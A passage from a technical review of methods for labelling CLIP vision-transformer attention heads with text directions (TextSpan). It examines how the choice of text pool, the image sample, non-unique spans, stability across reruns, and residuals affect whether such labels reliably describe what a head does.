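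Basile and colleagues describe some heads with high similarity as "highly activated" on a dataset. The measure doesn't show how active a head is, because multiplying all the strengths on one dataset by the same number doesn't change the similarity. A head could contribute almost nothing to the embeddings of satellite images and still have the same components as on ImageNet.

Even with the same images, the results can depend on which of a head's outputs is analyzed. The usual analysis uses the output at the class token, but a head also produces an output at every image patch. When Basile and colleagues examined the patch outputs of the letters head, the first principal component gave texts such as "vast natural landscape" and "An irregular shape", alongside "italic text". Descriptions of letters appeared only with the second component. The original label can still hold for the class token,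 which is the only token that contributes directly to the image embedding, but it describes only part of what the head does.

### Do ImageNet's components suffice for other tasks?

Basile and colleagues got a more reassuring result in a second experiment, which tested their ResiDual method on ten datasets. ResiDual learns a weight for every principal component of every head and MLP block, strengthening the components that help with a given classification task. They ran it with components computed on ImageNet and again with components from the dataset itself.

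| Version of ResiDual, OpenCLIP ViT-L | ImageNet components | Dataset's own components |
|---|---|---|
| All components of heads and MLP blocks | 92% | 92% |
| Heads only, components covering 90% of the variance | 91% | 91% |

These accuracies are averages, and the unmodified model averaged 70%. The choice of components did not change the accuracy by more than two percentage points on any dataset in either version.

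The restricted version is the harder test because it discards the weakest components, and a direction that matters for traffic signs could be among the weakest on ImageNet. Apparently few important directions are lost. But ResiDual learns its weights from labelled examples, so training can compensate for components that are not quite right. The result therefore shows that ImageNet's components are good enough for these tasks, but each component may not keep its meaning.

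The results of the two experiments are consistent if changing the images mostly changes the order and strength of a head's directions, and less often changes which directions it uses. In that case, a basis of 60 texts chosen on ImageNet should transfer well to other images, but the first five texts could be quite different. Gentile and colleagues' objection would then apply most strongly to the short lists that people read as labels.

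### Controls for pools and images

A study of how well texts describe heads should compare pools of equal size. It should take several random samples from the larger pools, to show how much the result varies by chance, and also test as many random vectors as there are texts in a pool. The researchers should fix the pools before looking at any head's labels, or at least report how many sentences they added for each property.

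One can test for circularity directly by removing a whole family of sentences and running TextSpan again. If removing every colour sentence greatly reduces the explained variance of the supposed colour heads at $m = 10$ but barely affects other heads, the colour texts captured variance that the rest of the pool could not. If the explained variance of the colour heads changes little, other texts can account for it about as well.

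The images used to choose the texts should be separate from those used to measure the result. If the sample is large, switching to held-out images from the same dataset will probably change the result little. With 50,000 images and normally distributed outputs, the sampling error of a variance estimate is only about 0.6%, so TextSpan can overfit only slightly. With 500 images, the error is about 6%, and overfitting is a greater concern when the pool contains thousands of candidates. Images from a different dataset provide a stronger test. One could choose texts on ImageNet and measure explained variance on sketches or street scenes, then choose texts again using the new images and compare both the scores and the lists of texts.

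## Why different texts can span the same directions

Even when the pool and the images are fixed, many other lists of texts may explain as much of a head's variance, and preserve as much accuracy, as the list that TextSpan returns. This hardly matters if the lists share a theme, but if their themes differ, the head's label depends on which list the search happened to find.

### Different texts with the same span

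Suppose a head's contributions lie in a plane. After projection into that plane, "red" has the vector (1, 0), "blue" (0.6, 0.8), "cat" (0.8, 0.6) and "dog" (0, 1). For an image whose contribution is (2, 1),

$$(2,1) = 1.25\,\text{red} + 1.25\,\text{blue} = 2.5\,\text{cat} - 0.5\,\text{dog}.$$

Both pairs can rebuild this vector and every other vector in the plane exactly. They therefore fit equally well, even though one pair suggests a colour head and the other an animal head.

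The same holds for any number of texts. Let the rows of $B$ be the vectors of the $m$ chosen texts, which we assume are linearly independent. The projection onto their span is $P = B^T(BB^T)^{-1}B$. Any other $m$ independent texts with the same span have vectors $AB$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, and their projection is

$$(AB)^T\big(AB\,B^TA^T\big)^{-1}AB = B^T(BB^T)^{-1}B = P.$$

The two sets of texts therefore give the same approximation for every image. Accuracy, explained variance, cosine similarity and nearest-neighbour overlap depend only on these approximations, so we cannot use them to determine which set describes the head better.

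Two short lists from a real pool of texts are unlikely to have exactly the same span, but the spans of long lists must overlap a great deal. Two 60-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space share at least 60 + 60 − 64 = 56 dimensions, so this much overlap is guaranteed for two bases of 60 texts even if they have no text in common. With 10 texts per list, the spans need not overlap.

### Texts that differ only outside the head's space

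TextSpan compares text embeddings only after projecting them from 768 dimensions onto the head's 64-dimensional output space. If the embeddings behave like random vectors, this projection keeps on average only 64/768, or about 8%, of their squared length, and the rest has no effect on which texts TextSpan selects.

If a head writes only colours, the projections of "a fire engine" and "a ripe tomato" could be almost identical, because both are red. TextSpan would then have little basis for choosing between them, but a reader who saw "a ripe tomato" might think that the head represents food.

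We can work out how little the full embeddings reveal about the projections. If two text embeddings have length 1 and each keeps 1/12 of its squared length in the head's space, then

$$\cos_{\text{full}} = \tfrac{1}{12}\cos_{\text{inside}} + \tfrac{11}{12}\cos_{\text{outside}}.$$

Two texts with identical projections have a full cosine of only 0.08 if their parts outside the head's space are perpendicular. Similar meanings also don't guarantee similar directions within a head, since two near-synonyms with a full cosine of 0.9 could have projections with a cosine anywhere from −0.2 to 1.

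Unrelated texts rarely have the same projection by chance. Among 3,498 random directions in 64 dimensions, the closest match to a given direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.44. Near-identical projections are more likely when two texts share a property that the head writes, as the fire engine and tomato texts do.

The same text can also stand for different directions in different heads. In Gandelsman and colleagues' lists, head 1 of layer 21 and head 13 of layer 22 have three of their first five texts in common: those about the Netherlands, the southeastern United States and the Australian bushlands. But TextSpan projects each text into a different space for each head. If the two spaces were random, the two projections of one text would have an average cosine of about 0.08. The real spaces may well be more alike, but the shared texts alone don't show that the two heads produce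 the same output.

### How a near-tie can change the whole list

TextSpan removes each chosen direction from the remaining candidates, so an early pick changes what later texts represent and which ones TextSpan chooses. When two candidates are almost tied, a small difference between image samples can therefore lead to a completely different list of texts.

Suppose a head's contributions have a variance of 4 along an axis for outdoor scenes and 1 along an axis for warm colours. The pool contains four texts of length 1:

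| Text | Outdoor axis | Warm axis | Score in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a beach" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.92 |
| "a ski slope" | 0.8 | −0.6 | 2.92 |
| "a sunset" | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.08 |
| "a snowdrift" | 0.6 | −0.8 | 2.08 |

The scores assume that the two axes are uncorrelated. If they have a small positive covariance in the sample of images, TextSpan picks "a beach" first. The vector for "a snowdrift" is perpendicular to the one for "a beach" and keeps its full length, whereas the vector for "a ski slope" shrinks slightly, to 0.96, so TextSpan picks "a snowdrift" second. If the covariance is slightly negative, TextSpan picks "a ski slope" first and "a sunset" second.

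The two lists have no texts in common, yet both span the plane and explain all the variance. In this case, a reader of either list would probably still say that the head deals with scenery.

### Texts that mark an absence

The variance of a set of numbers doesn't change if we reverse all their signs. TextSpan may therefore select a text because the head moves some images away from it, not towards it.

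Suppose a head adds nothing for 90% of images. For the other 10%, which show sunny beaches, it adds a vector of length 2 pointing directly away from "a photo at night". The variance along that text's direction is $2^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. If the head's output doesn't vary in any other way, TextSpan could list "a photo at night" even though the head adds nothing for photos taken at night.

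Looking at images can reveal the mistake. The images with the largest inner products would show a mix of things other than beaches, and those with the smallest would all show beaches. Gandelsman and colleagues retrieved the images with the largest inner products for the top ten texts of three randomly selected heads, and report that the images matched the texts in most cases, so the sign is probably right for those texts.

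For a given image, they also made heatmaps for the texts with the largest and the most negative coefficients in a head's output. For one image, the text with the largest coefficient in head 13 of layer 22 was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the regions that contributed to it showed the Eiffel Tower. Showing texts from both extremes is more informative than listing texts without signs.

Skewness could flag suspicious texts automatically. It is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cubed standard deviation. It is positive when a few images lie far along a text's direction and negative when a few lie far in the opposite direction. In the beach example it is −2.67, which would suggest that the text describes the wrong end. A value near zero could mean that both ends matter, as they might for a head that separates light images from dark ones.

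Signed coefficients do not settle the question either. Bu and Gandelsman report them for some of the neuron-head pairs of CLIP-ResNet. One pair, whose top images show clothing with butterflies, has +2.64 for "butterfly", −1.17 for "roses" and +0.91 for "grizzlies". The negative coefficient could mean that the direction marks the absence of roses, or it could just cancel a flower-related part of the "butterfly" vector. Another pair, whose top images show people, has +1.26 for "cnn", −1.25 for "cto" and −0.99 for "varsity". Each decomposition uses 64 words, so the coefficients can probably be interpreted only together.

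### A condition for uniqueness

Research on sparse approximation offers a classical condition under which a short combination is the only one possible. Let $\mu$ be the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between any two vectors in the dictionary. David Donoho and Michael Elad showed in 2003 that if a vector is an exact combination of $k$ dictionary vectors, no other combination of $k$ or fewer can produce it as long as

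$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

Joel Tropp showed in 2004 that orthogonal matching pursuit always finds the combination under the same condition. Choi, Lim and colleagues explain in *Beyond SAEs* (2026) that the dictionary vectors must be distinct enough that different sparse combinations don't give the same result.

To see why the formula holds, suppose two different combinations of $k$ vectors gave the same result. Subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most $2k$ vectors that equals zero. Let $a$ be its largest coefficient in absolute value, and take the inner product of the combination with the corresponding dictionary vector. That vector contributes $|a|$, and the other $2k-1$ contribute at most $\mu|a|$ each. They can cancel it only if $(2k-1)\mu \ge 1$, which the condition rules out.

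The requirement becomes strict very quickly.

| Texts in the combination ($k$) | $\mu$ must be below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.053 |
| 60 | 0.008 |

At $\mu = 0.9$, SpLiCE's cut-off for near-duplicates, the bound is 1.06, so it guarantees a unique decomposition only for an embedding made of a single concept.

Centring changes $\mu$, but probably not enough. It lowered the average cosine between Bhalla and colleagues' antonyms by the amount expected if all words shared a component that made up about 67% of each word's squared length. Removing such a component would reduce a cosine of 0.9 to about 0.69 and raise the bound to 1.22, but guaranteeing even two concepts would still require a much more varied vocabulary.

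No pool the size of TextSpan's could meet the condition for five texts. By the Welch bound, any set of $N$ directions in $d$ dimensions contains a pair whose cosine is at least $\sqrt{(N-d)/(d(N-1))}$ in absolute value. For 3,498 texts in a 64-dimensional head space, this is 0.124, which allows a guarantee for at most four texts. The actual pool contains pairs such as "Image with a yellow color" and "Image with a orange color", whose cosine is probably far higher.

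However, the condition is only sufficient, and combinations that violate it are often still unique. If every set of 64 projected texts is linearly independent, two different combinations of up to 32 texts each can't produce the same vector, because subtracting them would give a combination of at most 64 texts that equals zero. Different combinations of a few texts may therefore rarely produce exactly the same vector.

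But this more generous argument also assumes an exact fit, whereas a list of five or ten texts fits only approximately. To interpret a list, we need to know how many other lists fit almost as well, and neither result establishes this. Near-duplicates in the pool make such lists more likely. SITH's selection method, COMP, favours concepts similar to those it has already chosen, and so favours sets of texts that are hard to tell apart.

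### Two runs of TextSpan on the same model

Basile and colleagues reran TextSpan on the same ViT-L with the same pool of sentences, so we can compare some of their five-text lists with the originals.

| Head | In both lists | Only in the original | Only in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 8 | The letters V, F, D, T and X | None | None |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Arizona desert, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus | Alberta, Seoul | Ontario, Scottish highlands |
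| Layer 20, head 8 | "Vibrant urban energy" | Rioja, Borneo, Icelandic glaciers, "serene oceanside scene" | Galápagos Islands, Norway, "Evocative beauty", "A skirt" |

Two random lists of five from 3,498 sentences would share 0.007 texts on average, so even one shared text is far more than we would expect by chance. The letters head returned the same five texts, with V and F swapped. Two texts changed in the list for head 11 of layer 21, and "Picture taken in Cyprus" moved from fourth to first, but all five texts still name places. For head 8 of layer 20, only one text remained, and "A skirt" doesn't fit the label "Scenery" that Basile and colleagues give the head.

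The differences could come from the images or from the initial projection, which the two papers describe differently. Three heads are too few to judge how stable the lists are in general, especially since Basile and colleagues chose them as examples, but they show that the stability of individual texts varies greatly between heads.

A slightly different sample can change the order of TextSpan's picks when several directions have similar variances, because near-ties between candidates are then more likely. The agreement scores of Basile and colleagues, which compare TextSpan's texts with texts fitted to one principal component, suggest this explanation. The letters head had high agreement on the first component, so a single direction largely determines its list, whereas head 8 of layer 20 had low agreement.

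Their scores for the second component cover all 64 heads in the last four layers. In 37 heads the score is below 1, so the texts for the second component are about as similar to TextSpan's list as the pool is on average. Only seven heads have scores above 2. Head 0 of layer 22, whose texts describe patterns such as pointillism and houndstooth, has the highest score, 3.73. Head 10 of layer 23, whose texts describe numbers of objects, has a score of 2.90. For these two heads, a second direction also leads to texts similar to TextSpan's, so their themes are less likely to depend on one chance pick.

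The scores compare two methods, not two samples, so they don't directly test stability. A list could agree closely with the first component in one sample and still change in the next if the component changed.

### Preferred axes within a span

"Red, blue" and "cat, dog" explain the same variance because they have the same span, but sparsity can sometimes distinguish them. Suppose every image's contribution in the earlier example is a multiple of either the red vector or the blue vector. The contribution (2, 0) is then 2 red, but expressing it with the other pair takes 2.5 cat − 1.5 dog. Each image needs only one colour text but two animal texts, which is a reason to prefer the colours.

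In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLIP's image embeddings have preferred axes of this kind. They computed the singular vectors of a matrix of embeddings and measured kurtosis, which is high when most images have values near zero and a few have extreme ones. They also measured the highest sparsity that any rotation of the axes could achieve, according to the Varimax criterion. They compared the results with those for copies of the data in which they had rotated each embedding independently at random, which destroys any preferred axes.

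For ImageNet photographs in a ViT-L-14, kurtosis and the Varimax statistic both differed clearly from their values for the rotated copies. White-noise images showed no clear difference, with p-values of 0.62 for kurtosis and 0.81 for Varimax. The embeddings of real photographs therefore seem to have preferred axes.

Zhao and colleagues then used the Varimax rotation to find the axes. They prove that the rotation is unique, apart from the order and signs of the axes, if the images are independent samples, the strengths of the concepts in an image are independent of one another, and each strength has heavier tails than a normal distribution. It is doubtful that concept strengths are independent in photographs, where beaches and the sea usually appear together. Because the signs remain ambiguous, an axis alone doesn't show which end represents the presence of a concept, which is also true of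 TextSpan.

This result applies to whole embeddings rather than individual heads, and it makes the directions unique but not their names. Zhao and colleagues labeled the axes with the closest sentences in the pool that Gandelsman and colleagues had made, so the wording still depended on that pool. But the approach is promising for individual heads. If a head's contributions have preferred axes, one could check whether TextSpan's texts lie close to those axes or merely span the same space.

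### Stability in learned dictionaries

Most recent work on stability concerns dictionaries learned from the model's activations, without using texts. The best-known method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few learned directions. SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds can learn substantially different dictionaries.

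Choi and colleagues studied this on artificial data, where they knew the true directions. With 3,072 directions in 768 dimensions, one type of SAE found directions with an average cosine of 0.98 to the true ones. With about 12,000 directions, the average was 0.18. Across their experiments, dictionaries that agreed more closely between seeds were closer to the true directions, with a correlation of 0.90. For the coefficients, which measure how much of each direction an activation contains, the correlation was 0.99.

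These correlations suggest that low stability is a useful warning sign when we don't know the right answer. But a method can be stable and wrong. TextSpan has no random seed, so running it twice on the same texts and images gives the same list even if the list is misleading. A stability test of TextSpan is therefore informative only if the text pool or the images change. *DUNE* (2026), a study of the vision model DINOv2, includes principal component analysis in its stability test and notes that three runs on the same data should agree because principal component analysis is deterministic.

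Conclusions about whole heads can be more stable than the dictionaries used to reach them. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) uses learned dictionaries to rank attention heads in a CLIP ViT-B-16. When the dictionaries for the late layers were retrained with two other seeds, the head rankings had rank correlations of at least 0.989, and the set of selected heads did not change.

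The result was different for InternVL, a vision-language model. The overlap between the heads selected in two runs fell from 1.0 in the shallowest selected layer to 0.25 in the deepest, and intervening on the selected heads had no effect. The paper suggests that there was no localised circuit to find. This is a single case, but it fits the idea that unstable results are poor evidence of a specialised role.

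### Testing themes instead of texts

A defender of TextSpan can reply that a head's label depends on what its texts have in common, so it matters little whether the list contains Alberta or Ontario if we call the head a location head either way. The rerun by Basile and colleagues supports this reply for the letters and location heads, but less clearly for the scenery head.

A broad theme can recur by chance. If a fifth of the texts in the pool named places, 67% of random five-text lists would contain at least one place, but only 0.03% would consist entirely of places. Finding a place in both runs' lists would therefore be weak evidence of a shared theme, while finding five out of five in both would be strong evidence. People who choose the theme after reading the lists can also make it vague enough to fit almost anything.

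A fairer test would fix the themes in advance:

1. Sort every sentence in the pool into themes such as colours, letters, places and numbers, before looking at any head's texts.
2. Draw 100 random halves of the pool, each with a new random sample of images.
3. Run TextSpan on every head for each draw, with $m = 10$.
4. For each head, compare the texts, spans and themes of every pair of runs.

Two random halves of the pool share only about half their sentences, so the comparison of texts should count only sentences that were available in both runs. For the spans, one can use

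$$S = \frac{1}{m}\,\text{tr}(P_1P_2),$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the projections onto the two text bases. This is 1 for identical spans and averages $m/64$ for random ones, so high overlap between large bases proves little. For the themes, the baseline should come from comparing lists for different heads, since these share whatever bias the pool has.

If the texts change but the spans and themes stay the same, the theme is a reasonable label and the individual texts don't matter. If the spans stay the same but the themes change, the head is like the "red, blue" and "cat, dog" example, and the spans give no reason to prefer either label. If the spans change too, a list from a single run may reflect the sample more than the head. Repeating the test while resampling only the pool or only the images would show which of them causes the changes.

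Researchers could also check a label without extra runs by publishing the runners-up alongside the chosen text, since TextSpan already scores every candidate in each round. If the closest runners-up to "A photo with the letter V" are other letters, the label is fairly reliable. If they include "a ladder" and "a pair of scissors", the head may respond to slanted lines in general, including those in letters.

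## What the text directions leave unexplained

A text basis can be stable and still omit much of what a head does, and the heads that TextSpan describes are only part of the model. With 60 texts for each late head, the approximation loses 2.48 percentage points of ImageNet accuracy. Some of that loss comes from components that no text describes, and some from the part of each head's output that lies outside its text basis. The text directions also omit how components affect one another before the heads produce their contributions, and this test can't detect that omission.

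### Components averaged before any text is chosen

Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the direct contributions of all MLP blocks in three OpenCLIP models. In a separate test, they mean-ablated the part of each head's contribution that comes from the class token rather than the image patches. The table shows zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

| Model | Original | MLPs ablated | Class-token part ablated | Both ablated |
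|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 69.37% | 67.32% |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 74.38% | 73.87% |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.89% | 76.29% |

They also ablated the attention layers cumulatively, starting from the first, but plotted the small losses from the early layers without listing numbers.

The full approximation of ViT-L-14 loses 2.48 points of accuracy, and averaging the MLPs alone loses 1.13. The other 1.35 points may not all come from the texts, because the full approximation also averages the 20 early attention layers. To isolate the effect of the texts, we would subtract the full approximation's 72.77% from the accuracy with the MLPs and early attention layers averaged and the 64 late heads left intact, but Gandelsman and colleagues don't report that accuracy. The class-token results don't help either, because the approximation keeps the class-token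 part of each late head's contribution and projects it onto the texts with the rest.

Even if we had a separate figure for every component, the individual losses would not sum to the loss from ablating the components together. In ViT-L-14, ablating the MLPs lowers accuracy by 1.13 points and ablating the class-token part lowers it by 0.87, but ablating both lowers it by 1.38, which is 0.62 less than the sum of the separate losses. That discrepancy is almost half of the 1.35 points we were trying to explain. In ViT-B-16, accuracy is higher after ablating both than after ablating the MLPs alone.

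This can happen because a prediction changes only when the correct class loses its lead. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.5, ablating the MLPs lowers the lead by 0.8, and ablating the class-token part raises it by 0.4. Ablating the MLPs alone causes a mistake, and ablating the class-token part as well corrects it. Two ablations can also cause a mistake together that neither causes alone, for example if each lowers a lead of 0.5 by 0.3.

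Another part of the 2.48 points may arise because TextSpan drops the constant term in each head's contribution, rather than because the texts capture variation poorly. Adding the constant back would show how much accuracy is lost by dropping it.

One could divide the loss fairly among three changes by testing all eight combinations of them: averaging the MLPs, averaging the early attention layers and projecting the late heads. Each change's share would be the loss it adds, averaged over the six possible orders of making the changes, and the shares would sum to exactly 2.48 points.

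The direct effect of the MLPs may also be larger on other datasets. Basile and colleagues kept all the attention heads of OpenCLIP's ViT-L and set everything else to zero. Average accuracy on ten datasets fell from 70% to 62%. It fell from 74% to 59% on the scene dataset SUN397 but stayed at 41% on the house-number dataset SVHN. Part of the average loss probably comes from removing the constant contributions, which mean-ablation would have kept. But the ImageNet result is still weak evidence that the MLPs contribute little on other kinds of images.

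The MLPs would also be hard to describe with a few texts. When Basile and colleagues decomposed the MLPs' outputs, the five texts for layer 20 included "Picture taken in a zoo or wildlife sanctuary", "Intense motorsport race" and "Nostalgic vibe". They attribute such mixtures to superposition, in which one component represents many unrelated concepts.

### Possible explanations for a head's residual

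A head's residual for image $I$ is

$$\rho(I) = c(I) - \text{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}\,c(I),$$

where $c(I)$ is the head's contribution and $\mathcal{T}$ its text basis. The pool of 3,498 sentences almost certainly spans the roughly 64 dimensions of a head's output, so a long enough list would leave no residual at all. The existence of a residual therefore doesn't mean that no combination of texts could describe the missing part. It means that $m$ texts were not enough, and there are several possible reasons.

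**The pool may lack the right concept.** Gentile and colleagues give the example of a direction that represents a red apple when the pool contains only "red" and "apple". Either word alone would be misleading. Combining them works if CLIP's vector for a red apple lies close to the plane they span. Otherwise, the combination leaves a residual that "a red apple" would have removed. One test is to add new texts to the pool, keep $m$ fixed and see whether the residual shrinks on held-out images. A larger pool helps even if the additions are meaningless, so the comparison should be with a pool enlarged by the same number of random vectors.

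**The head may respond to a visual property that has no short description.** This might be a particular spacing of stripes or the way sharpness varies across a photograph. A property can also be easy for people to describe but hard for CLIP's text encoder to represent, as SpLiCE's results for negated words suggest. New texts would not remove this kind of residual, but it should change systematically if one edits the image, for example by gradually changing the spacing of the stripes.

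**The residual may be noise.** CLIP's image encoder gives the same output every time it processes the same image, so noise can only mean sensitivity to details that don't matter, such as compression artefacts. To measure it, one can make a slightly altered copy of every image and compare the residuals $\rho_k$ and $\rho'_k$ of the two versions, after subtracting their averages:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k \langle \rho_k, \rho'_k\rangle}{\sqrt{\sum_k \lVert\rho_k\rVert^2 \,\sum_k \lVert\rho'_k\rVert^2}}.$$

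A value near 1 means the residual is reproducible, and a value near 0 means it is mostly noise. The same calculation for the part inside the text basis provides a baseline.

A similar comparison could show whether the content that Bhalla and colleagues call non-semantic is noise or a reproducible visual property that SpLiCE's vocabulary doesn't cover.

Basile and colleagues use "noise" differently, to mean components that lower accuracy on a task. They kept the 5% of heads in OpenCLIP's ViT-L (about 19 of 384) whose outputs correlated most strongly with the model's output, and set all other components to zero. Average accuracy on the ten datasets was 71%, compared with 70% for the intact model and 33% for randomly chosen heads. Accuracy rose from 54% to 74% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but fell from 74% to 70% on SUN397, a dataset of scenes. Components that interfere with recognising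 digits may therefore help to recognise scenes.

**The head's outputs may lie on a curve.** Text directions span a flat subspace, so it can take several of them to represent a curve along which only one property varies. Suppose a property $x$ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the head outputs $(x, x^2)$. A text direction along the first axis captures $x$ completely but explains only 79% of the variance. The other 21% contains no new information, because $x$ determines $x^2$. One can detect this by training a nonlinear model to predict the residual from the text coefficients and testing it on new images. A linear model would fail because $x$ and $x^2$ are uncorrelated.

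The four explanations predict different results if $m$ stays fixed.

| Cause of the residual | Shrinks with new texts | Similar for a slightly altered image | Predictable from the text coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept missing from the pool | Yes | Yes | Not in general |
| Property without a short description | No | Yes | Not in general |
| Noise | No | No | No |
| Curvature | Little | Yes | Yes, by a nonlinear model |

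A real residual could have all four causes, so the useful result would be how much of its variance each one accounts for.

### How curved are the heads' outputs?

Basile and colleagues compared a linear and a nonlinear estimate of a head's dimension. The linear estimate is the number of principal components that explain 99% of the head's variance. The nonlinear estimate, TwoNN, compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points locally fill $d$ dimensions, the second distance is more than $t$ times the first for a fraction $t^{-d}$ of them. With $t = 2$, this fraction is one half in one dimension and about 0.1% in ten.

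In the early layers, the two estimates were similar. The linear estimate then kept rising towards the output, while the nonlinear one peaked around the middle of the network and fell towards the end. The share of variance along the first principal component dropped from about 50% in early layers to about 10% in late ones. Basile and colleagues found the same general pattern in OpenAI's CLIP, OpenCLIP, BLIP (another vision-language model) and two kinds of vision transformer trained without text. They conclude that the outputs of late heads lie on increasingly curved surfaces.

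They plotted the estimates for heads but printed exact values for MLP blocks. These are some of the values for OpenCLIP's ViT-L.

| Layer | Linear dimension | Nonlinear dimension | Variance along the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9.0 | 81% |
| 5 | 159 | 25.0 | 27% |
| 9 | 373 | 31.3 | 18% |
| 20 | 458 | 11.8 | 19% |
| 23 | 474 | 17.6 | 12% |

The gap can't be as large for heads, since their outputs can span only about 64 dimensions. In layer 0, the nonlinear estimate is higher than the linear one, which would be impossible if both measured exactly the same thing. The linear estimate ignores the last 1% of the variance, but that 1% can affect which points are nearest neighbours.

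The two estimates could also differ widely without curvature. Suppose the images form a thousand separate groups, one for each ImageNet class, and the outputs within each group lie along a short straight line. Nearest neighbours would usually belong to the same group, so TwoNN would return a dimension close to 1. The centres of the groups could still be spread over all 64 dimensions, and the linear estimate would count those dimensions. The remedy would then be to use different texts for different groups of images, not to fit a curved surface. Repeating both estimates within single classes would help distinguish the two cases.

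This matters most in the late layers that TextSpan describes. If a few underlying properties produce most of the variation there, counting the many directions needed to reproduce a head overestimates how many separate things it represents.

### Indirect effects

The sum over heads reproduces CLIP's image embedding exactly once the other components are included, so indirect effects are not a missing piece of the embedding. They are already part of the contributions of later components. The formula for second-order effects, from Gandelsman and colleagues' study of neurons, makes this clear. The effect of neuron $n$ in layer $l$ through later attention heads is

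$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l'=l+1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_i p_i^{l,n}(I)\,a_i^{l',h}(I)\; P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}.$$

Here $p_i^{l,n}$ is the neuron's activation at token $i$, $a_i^{l',h}$ is a later head's attention to that token, and $w^{l,n}$ is the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream. The later head multiplies this vector by its matrix $W_{VO}^{l',h}$, and $P$ projects the result into the joint space. The formula leaves out normalisation. Every term is already part of some later head's contribution, so adding $\phi_n^l$ to the sum over heads would count it twice.

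A text basis can therefore reproduce a head's output perfectly without showing where that output came from. In OpenAI's ViT-B-32, accuracy was 29.6% when the second-order effects of layer 9 were mean-ablated, compared with 52.3% when later layers could compensate. If the unmodified model reaches at least 52.3%, ablating these effects lowers accuracy by at least 22.7 points. By comparison, ablating the direct effects of every MLP block in OpenCLIP's ViT-B-16 lowered accuracy by 3.18 points, although the two models differ in patch size and training data.

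The largest second-order effects in ViT-B-32 came from layers 8 to 10 of its 12 layers. In ViT-L-14, the model for which TextSpan's lists exist, the effects were spread over more layers, and the largest drop from ablating one layer was smaller. The 22.7 points therefore do not estimate what TextSpan's account of ViT-L-14 omits.

Second-order effects are also only some of a neuron's indirect effects. A neuron can change where a later head attends or affect neurons in later layers, and Gandelsman and colleagues measured neither effect separately.

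The heads that TextSpan describes have indirect effects too. A head in layer 20 changes the input to layers 21, 22 and 23, but its text basis covers only what it adds directly to the output. The head can also write into the 256 dimensions that the final projection discards. Later layers can use that information, but no text direction can describe it.

### How to test a residual

Measuring accuracy after removing a residual shows whether the residual is necessary for classification, but not what it contains. If the text part and the residual both indicate that a photo shows a dog, removing either one might leave the prediction unchanged.

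A direct test is to classify images from the residual alone. One would replace the text part of every late head, and all other components, with their averages:

$$M_{\text{res}}(I) = \sum_{(l,h)\,\in\,\text{last 4 layers}} \rho^{l,h}(I) + b.$$

The constant $b$ is the sum of those averages. If accuracy on ImageNet is far above the chance level of 0.1%, the residuals contain information about the classes. This is possible even with 60 texts per head, because the basis leaves about four dimensions of each head uncovered. Over 64 heads, these could add up to as many as 256 of the joint space's 768 dimensions.

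A low accuracy would be harder to interpret, because zero-shot classification detects only information along the class names' text directions. A probe, a small classifier trained on internal vectors, can find information in other directions. One could train probes on the residuals to predict the class and properties such as sharpness, lighting or camera angle, then test them on new images. Probes trained on shuffled labels would reveal overfitting, and probes trained on the same number of random directions from the same heads would show how much information to expect from arbitrary directions.

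The probe's result also depends on whether it receives the residuals separately or as a sum. If two heads write the same property with opposite signs, a probe on the separate residuals can find it, but the property cancels in the sum and never reaches the embedding. Probing the separate residuals therefore tests whether the texts describe the heads fully, while probing the sum tests what the embedding loses.

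Comparing the residual with what remains after $m$ principal components would separate the variance lost by using few directions from the variance lost by requiring those directions to come from texts, just as it would for accuracy. If ten texts explain 35% of a head's variance and ten principal components explain 50%, then 15 of the 65 unexplained points come from requiring texts, and the other 50 come from using only ten directions. If a probe could recover sharpness from the text residual but not from the PCA residual, sharpness would be among the head's main directions but not captured by the texts.

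No one seems to have published results for CLIP from classifying images with only the residual of a text basis, training a probe on that residual, or comparing it with a PCA residual of equal size. The closest published experiments remove a residual and measure how much accuracy drops. Bu and Gandelsman did this for neurons in CLIP-ResNet and found that a few principal components preserved most of the accuracy.

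The study of second-order effects provides a more extreme case. For layer 9 of ViT-B-32, the first principal component explained 48.2% of the variance in the neurons' second-order effects. Replacing the effects with that component discarded about half of their variance but barely reduced accuracy. However, this experiment changed only one layer at a time, so the rest of the model could have supplied much of the same information.

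Basile and colleagues tested a restricted version of ResiDual that discards the MLP blocks and the weakest components of each head. On average, it reduced the accuracy of OpenCLIP's ViT-L only slightly. But BLIP's accuracy on house numbers fell from 81% to 77%, so the discarded parts probably contained something useful for reading digits. We can't tell whether it was in the MLPs or in the weak head components.

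## What a text label justifies saying about a head's function

Gandelsman and colleagues label head 11 of layer 22 "Colors" because its first five texts describe colours and tones. This label could mean only that colour texts approximate the head's output well, or it could mean that CLIP depends on the head to recognise colours. These claims require different evidence, and most published tests support only the first.

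### Five claims about a head

The table lists what a label might mean, from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | Combinations of the listed texts reproduce the head's output | High explained variance on new images, compared with random texts |
| Sensitivity | The output changes when the property changes | Images that differ in the property and in little else |
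| Selectivity | The output changes little when anything else changes | Images that differ in other ways while the property stays fixed |
| Use | CLIP's decisions depend on the property through this head | Removing the head changes those decisions more than removing comparable heads does |
| Exclusivity | No other component does the same work | Removing the head ends nearly all of the property's influence |

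The order is only a rough guide, because a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. For example, CLIP could use a head for colour even if the head also responds to texture, so a head can be used for a property without being selective for it.

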